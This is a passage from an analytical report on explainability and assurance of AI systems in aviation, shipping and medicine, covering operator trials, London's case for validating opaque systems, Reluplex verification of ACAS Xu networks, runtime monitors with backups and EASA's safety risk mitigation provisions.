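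In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations on displays with four levels of transparency. More transparent displays improved situation awareness without increasing workload. Transparency also affected how long navigators took to understand a situation.

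This is the clearest evidence that transparency helps trained operators understand what an automated system is about to do. But the navigators were asked only to interpret the display, not to decide whether to let the ship carry out a manoeuvre. An officer might understand that the ship is about to turn to starboard without realising that the system has not detected a fishing boat.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used an imperfect aid in a simplified simulation of ships avoiding collisions. When the instructions told participants which features the aid considered, they followed its recommendations more often and performed better, but this doesn't show that they got better at spotting its errors. In an earlier study, *When Transparency Fails* (2022), the same researchers added a confidence measure to some of the aid's recommendations to help people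 judge when to follow them, but it didn't help.

### Air traffic controllers and their own style

The European MAHALO project examined whether AI advice for air traffic controllers should come with an explanation or resemble what the controller would have done anyway. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. The Italian controllers averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish controllers 16.5.

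The controllers first solved 36 conflicts, in each of which two aircraft were on course to collide. Four to six weeks later they returned and supervised an automated agent that detected conflicts and advised a change of heading. The researchers varied two things:

- **Whose style the advice followed.** It matched the controller's own earlier solutions, the average of the group, or a solution that a computer had optimised without regard to anyone's preferences.
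- **How much the display explained.** It showed only the advised heading, or added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or added both the diagram and a sentence stating how far apart the aircraft would pass.

Each controller completed 18 runs, covering all nine combinations in each of two traffic scenarios. The researchers recorded whether controllers accepted or changed the advice, how quickly they responded, and how they rated their agreement, understanding and workload.

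The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on any of these measures. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more of it. In one Italian scenario, more explanation increased agreement with the group's style of advice but reduced agreement with the other two.

The style of the advice mattered, but not consistently. In one scenario, Swedish controllers preferred advice in their own style to the optimised advice. In one of the Italian scenarios, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the "personal" advice, which was meant to match their own style. They changed the planned separation in the optimised advice by 0.54 nautical miles on average, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice.

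One reason is that the personal advice was only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers had only six solutions from each controller for each type of conflict, too few to train a stable model of an individual, so they constructed the advice from patterns in those solutions. Most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way every time. The optimised advice also used different target distances between aircraft in the two countries, about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden.

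Westin and colleagues then divided the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the half whose habits were closer typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 miles. The explanation may have helped controllers see whether the advice suited them. The evidence is only suggestive, because each group had seven or nine members. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four scenarios allow 84 such comparisons, and Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, where about four would be expected by chance.

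They conclude that explanations should help operators judge whether advice suits the situation, even if operators then accept less of it. EASA could adopt the same aim in its guidance on EXP-13.

In the project's design guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) add that a controller may not need a developer's insight into a neural network. They think that in an urgent situation it would be enough to know how far apart the aircraft will pass. They also conclude that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing. The trial can't support that conclusion, because the researchers never planted wrong advice and the Italian controllers had no button to reject advice. In service, a controller doesn't know beforehand which advice is right, and an explanation would be most valuable when the advice is wrong.

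CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the controllers were open to using the system but less keen to accept its proposals without inspecting them first.

### Pilots and drivers

Evidence from pilots is limited and partly contradictory. In one experiment in the review, airline pilots worked as ground operators who had to divert aircraft to other landing sites. A planning tool recommended a site, and the pilots checked whether the recommendation was valid. The pilots checked less when the tool was more transparent. The display may have given them the information they needed, or it may only have reassured them. Counting how many bad diversions they approved would show which explanation is right.

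In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. Automation could take over any task and perform it at a level of about 80 to 85%. In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the system's estimate of the pilot's workload and the thresholds at which it would hand tasks over.

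The report's summary states that the panel increased workload, reduced understanding and anticipation, and did not increase trust. It recommends leaving such panels off by default. But some of the report's averages don't match the summary.

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the task (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
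| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Rated trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Pilots rated their workload almost the same with and without the panel. With it, their efficiency was higher and their anticipation score more than doubled. Only the results for understanding and trust match the summary. Until somebody resolves these contradictions, the study is poor evidence for or against transparency.

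Its more consistent finding is that pilots scored higher on understanding when they could decide for themselves whether to hand over a task (0.84) than when the system took over without asking (0.64). Giving pilots control over the automation may therefore improve their understanding more than giving them more information about it.

The review's two experiments with drivers are less useful for judging reliance because participants watched a self-driving car and never had to intervene, whatever it did. More recently, in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied remote supervisors of automated vehicles and found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions. This addresses under-reliance, but a safety engineer would also want to know whether the supervisors still intervened when necessary.

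### Why wrong advice is missing from the trials

A trial can measure calibration only if it includes wrong outputs and records how often people accept them. The table shows whether each of the main trials meets these two conditions.

| Trial | Trained for the job? | Wrong outputs included? | Acceptance of wrong outputs reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, unmanned vehicles | No, participants played the role | Yes, in 3 of 8 missions | Yes |
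| Skraaning and Jamieson, nuclear plant | Yes | No recommendations to judge | No |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, ships | Yes | No recommendations to judge | No |
| Westin and colleagues, air traffic | Yes | None planted | No |
| Vogl and colleagues, Army aviators | Pilots, but on simplified tasks | Yes, through imperfect automation | No |

None of these trials measured how often trained operators accept wrong advice, so the result a safety case most needs is missing for controllers, plant operators and ship's officers.

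Part of the difficulty is that failures at realistic rates are too rare to study. If the air traffic agent had given wrong advice once in 1,000 times, the 32 controllers' 576 runs would probably have included one error or none. Researchers can make failures more common, as Mercado and colleagues did, but then participants learn to expect them and may check more than they would at work.

Another approach is to let each operator work with a reliable system for a long time and then introduce a single unexpected failure. This is more realistic but yields only one observation per person. With 34 navigators, the number recruited for the ship trial, and half of them using each of two displays, the margin of error on the difference between the displays would be about 34 percentage points. If one display reduced how often navigators accepted wrong advice from 60% to 40%, the trial would probably not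 find a significant benefit. To detect a difference of that size reliably, researchers would need about 100 navigators for each display, roughly six times as many in total.

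## Can a system be approved without an explanation of how it works?

There is little evidence that explanations help people catch wrong outputs, and almost none that they help trained operators do so. Some researchers conclude that regulators should ask for proof that an AI system works without insisting on knowing how. Their best examples come from medicine.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to argue that if careful trials show that an opaque AI system works, regulators have the same reason to accept it as they had to accept these drugs.

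London also points out that plausible explanations have done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why they would work. A rule that favoured readable models over more accurate ones would leave some patients undiagnosed, and London calls such a blanket preference a "lethal prejudice". Rudin would reply that readable models are often just as accurate, but London's point still applies when they are less accurate.

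*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion, preferring rigorous validation to explanations of individual cases. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but that a clinician often can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction makes sense, and falls back on intuition. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes a related argument by Babic and colleagues that a post hoc explanation only approximates the black box, which still makes the decisions.

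Under London's proposal, regulators would approve a system only for the task on which its developers had validated it. Developers would look for conditions in which the system becomes inaccurate, compare it with current practice in clinical trials, and keep auditing it once it is in use.

London also limits the argument to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. Structural engineers, by contrast, can calculate how a bridge will carry a load, so they can justify a design that nobody has built before. Aircraft makers are in both positions, because they understand lift and braking as well as bridge builders understand steel but can't write down what makes a pattern of pixels an image of a runway.

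### What a trial leaves out

Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but deny that regulators have to choose between the two. Trials often recruit unrepresentative patients, and their results go out of date. They also think the comparison with drugs is misguided, because hospitals already demand more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because someone has to control the ways it can fail. Cinà and colleagues would also use explanations before a trial, to discard clinically implausible models without the expense of testing them on patients.

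*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' working understanding of a black box and the accuracy of the decisions they make with it. The experiments with clinicians support this only weakly, since explanations restored little of the accuracy clinicians lost when they used a biased model.

For engineers, the more serious objection to relying on trials is that a trial supports claims only about conditions like those it sampled. Suppose a runway detector always fails in a kind of low-sun glare that occurs on one approach in 1,000. A trial of 500 approaches has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never including this glare, but a fleet that makes 100,000 landings a year will encounter it about 100 times.

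A longer trial would probably find this fault, but the rule of three implies that trials for the rarest faults would be impractically long. No trial can sample a condition that doesn't exist yet, such as a new design of approach light. Every copy of the software has the same fault, so it could fail on several aircraft landing in the same glare on the same evening.

A regulator who accepts a system without an explanation therefore needs other evidence about conditions that the trial missed.

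### Proving a property of a collision-avoidance system

Formal verification can provide such evidence. It is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. Its best-known application to neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Certification tests of the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a fault at an input between those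 tested.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of prototype networks for this system. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards you. The property covers only cases where both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or faster.

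The program, also called Reluplex, searches for a counterexample. It turns the network into a set of equations, then adds the input ranges and the condition that "clear of conflict" gets the best score. If these have no solution, the property holds for every input in those ranges, including those nobody tested.

The search is hard because each network has 300 hidden units, and each unit passes on a positive value but turns a negative one into zero. Trying both cases for every unit would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex postpones these choices and calculates upper and lower limits for each unit, which often show that only one case is possible. For this property, it made at most 22 nested choices on average. It proved the property for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours altogether.

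Other properties gave mixed results.

| Requirement | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| Keep the score for "clear of conflict" within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice in the same situation | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
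| Never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in time |
| After advising "weak left" with a large vertical separation, advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The last counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had also shown, and the engineers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

A proof covers only the property it states, which may be less than it seems. In the property that held for all 42 networks, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and would cover the remaining distance in less than a second. The proof rules out a gross error, but it doesn't show that the network warns early enough to prevent a collision. It also assumes that the sensor readings are right. Katz and colleagues add that Reluplex rounds its calculations for speed, so its results are not strictly guaranteed.

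### How far such proofs scale

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven tools on 25 sets of problems. A correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, so a false proof was far worse than no answer. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on the output of each layer and splits the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose. It can analyse many kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models.

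The competition's problems included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, so size alone no longer prevents engineers from trying to verify a network. But the problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, and Kaulen and colleagues describe neural network verification as an open problem. One competing tool offers a statistical method for larger networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. In November 2026, *Conv-Reluplex*, which adapts Reluplex to the convolutional networks used for images, still cited the success with ACAS Xu as evidence of the technique's potential.

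The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe a dangerous encounter as a range of numbers. Nobody can describe every picture of a runway that way. Engineers therefore can't state the property they most want to prove about a runway detector, that it finds every runway, and more computing power won't help them state it.

### A monitor with a simple backup

Engineers can also leave the network unexplained and limit the damage it can do. Suppose a neural network steers an aircraft towards the runway. A separate monitor uses satellite navigation to check that the aircraft is inside a safe corridor around the published approach path. If the aircraft starts to leave the corridor, the monitor disconnects the network, and a conventional autopilot makes the aircraft climb away.

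The safety case no longer needs the claim that the network never steers the aircraft out of the corridor, but it needs several other claims instead.

| Claim | What the evidence must be about |
|---|---|
| The system notices in time when the aircraft starts to leave the corridor | The monitor and its position sensors |
| The aircraft can climb away safely from any point where the monitor intervenes | The backup autopilot |
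| Whatever misleads the network does not also mislead the monitor or disable the backup | The design as a whole |
| The system does not abandon too many good approaches | The network and the monitor |
| The guidance inside the corridor is accurate enough for landing | The network |

Engineers can use established methods to support the claims about the monitor and backup, because both are ordinary, readable code. They still need evidence about the network, but mostly for more modest claims that testing can support.

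Even a very reliable monitor gives much less protection if it shares a few failures with the network. Suppose the network steers wrongly once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or backup fails to cope once in 100,000 such cases. If the failures are independent, the aircraft leaves the corridor unprotected once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that 1% of the network's errors have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a power fault. The rate rises to about once in 100,000 hours, which is a thousand times higher.

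A monitor of this kind checks whether the aircraft is safe without checking whether the network's output is correct. If simple code could judge every output of a runway detector, the detector would be unnecessary. ACAS Xu is an exception because the original table contains the right answers. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note that networks alone can't compress such a table without errors, and describe a hybrid design, Safety Net, that saves memory while guaranteeing that the compressed data is correct.

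Other monitors check the network's inputs, as EASA asks under EXP-05. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) treats these checks as essential to any guarantee of performance. However, a monitor for unfamiliar images is much harder to check than one for position. Cinà and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model's estimates of its own uncertainty did not reliably reveal unfamiliar medical data. An input monitor therefore needs its own performance test.

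The approach also depends on having something safe to switch to. An aircraft with enough fuel can usually abandon a landing and try again, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't simply stop.

### Limits on authority and staged deployment

Designers can also restrict what a network can do. A few lines of code can prevent it from banking an aircraft by more than 20 degrees, and a reviewer can confirm that they work. This check proves that the bank will never exceed 20 degrees, but it doesn't show whether the aircraft should be turning at all.

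If a system is limited by requiring a person to approve each action, the safety case needs evidence that trained operators reject wrong proposals, and that evidence is missing. EASA accordingly treats a system's authority separately from its criticality, and notes that even a system that only improves what a pilot perceives could be safety-critical.

Staged deployment gives a system more authority as evidence accumulates. An airline might first record the network's output without showing it to the crew, then display it as advice, and finally let the network steer. EASA's levels of AI follow a similar sequence, which most of the aviation industry plans to use. EASA also wants developers to set target values and thresholds in advance, so they can tell from service data whether their design assumptions hold.

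Each stage provides evidence from real weather and real airports, which is better than evidence from a test set. But an early stage can't fully test a later one. A network that only gives advice never has to recover from its own steering errors, because the pilot is flying. Service records also cover only the conditions the aircraft encountered.

EASA mentions licensing AI agents as a longer-term possibility. Authorities already license pilots without examining how their brains work, so this would extend London's argument from drugs to pilots. But examiners can rely on testing a pilot in a sample of situations because they have long experience of how people learn and make mistakes. A network that passes the same examination may fail in situations that no licensed pilot would find difficult.

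### What EASA allows when the black box stays closed

EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to understand a system's inner workings well enough to meet all the agency's objectives on explainability and learning assurance. It therefore provides for "safety risk mitigation", an extra layer of protection against the remaining risk.

Under objective SRM-01, the applicant plans all the other assurance work and then decides whether it leaves too much risk. The decision depends on how fully the applicant has met the explainability and learning assurance objectives, and on any relevant experience in service. Extra protection is more likely to be needed if the AI has more authority or a more critical function. If it is needed, the applicant provides it under SRM-02. EASA suggests a monitor that can disable the AI and hand over to a traditional backup. Where appropriate, users could also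 have a switch to turn the AI off if its errors distract them.

So EASA could approve a system that nobody can fully explain. The provision can make up for partly unmet objectives on explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics. The protection becomes part of the safety assessment and may have to be independent of the AI. EASA gives no figure for how much explanation is enough, so applicants have to argue the point case by case.

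EASA also initially excludes learned components from the two highest assurance levels, A and B, even with extra protection. It sets equivalent limits for air traffic management and intends to revisit all these limits as experience grows.

In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes assign a lower assurance level to a part because an independent part protects against its failure. EASA doesn't allow this for items inside an AI component, so an applicant can't avoid the exclusion by putting conventional checking software inside the component and claiming that the network needs less assurance. EASA's wording is less clear about whether a monitor outside the component could lower the level of the whole component, so an applicant should settle this with EASA before choosing a design.

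For functions below the excluded levels, there is a reasonable case for approving a system without a full explanation if it has a safe fallback and service conditions stay close to those in the tests. London's argument supports approval in those circumstances, but not in untested conditions.

### What explanation still has to do

Trials, proofs and monitors check a system against written requirements. They can't show that an important requirement is missing or that an existing one is wrong.

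London discusses a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The prediction was accurate, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care might have sent these patients home.

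London blames the proposed use of the network rather than its opacity, and recommends validating a system for the exact decision it will support. That is sound advice, but somebody first has to realise that predicting deaths under current care is different from deciding who needs care. An explanation showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk would prompt a doctor to ask why, and the answer would lead to a new requirement that engineers could test.

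One ACAS Xu requirement turned out to be wrong. For a distant, slow aircraft, 35 networks scored "clear of conflict" as the worst advice, and the proofs alone didn't show whether this was dangerous. The engineers found that the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, and judged the behaviour acceptable. They needed this explanation to decide whether to change the networks or the requirement.

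Explanation is also necessary when a company wants to use a system outside the conditions it has tested. Suppose a runway detector has passed its tests at 50 airports, and an airline wants to use it at another that has a new kind of approach light. If engineers have shown that the detector relies on the painted stripes and ignores the lights, they have reason to expect similar results there. If they don't know what it relies on, they have to test it again. The mastectomy example is a warning against trusting such reasoning too far, so the engineers should still check their prediction on some approaches to the new airport before relying on it.

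Accident investigators need an explanation too. A trial shows how often a system failed, and a monitor's records show when the monitor intervened, but neither shows why the system failed.

A working monitor lets engineers begin this investigation before an accident, because each intervention records an error that did no harm. Suppose the monitor ends 30 approaches in a year, 24 of them at one airport near sunset. The backup worked every time, so a regulator who looked only at outcomes would see no problem. An engineer who finds that low sun misleads the network can correct the training data, restrict evening landings in the meantime, and check whether the same glare could affect the monitor.
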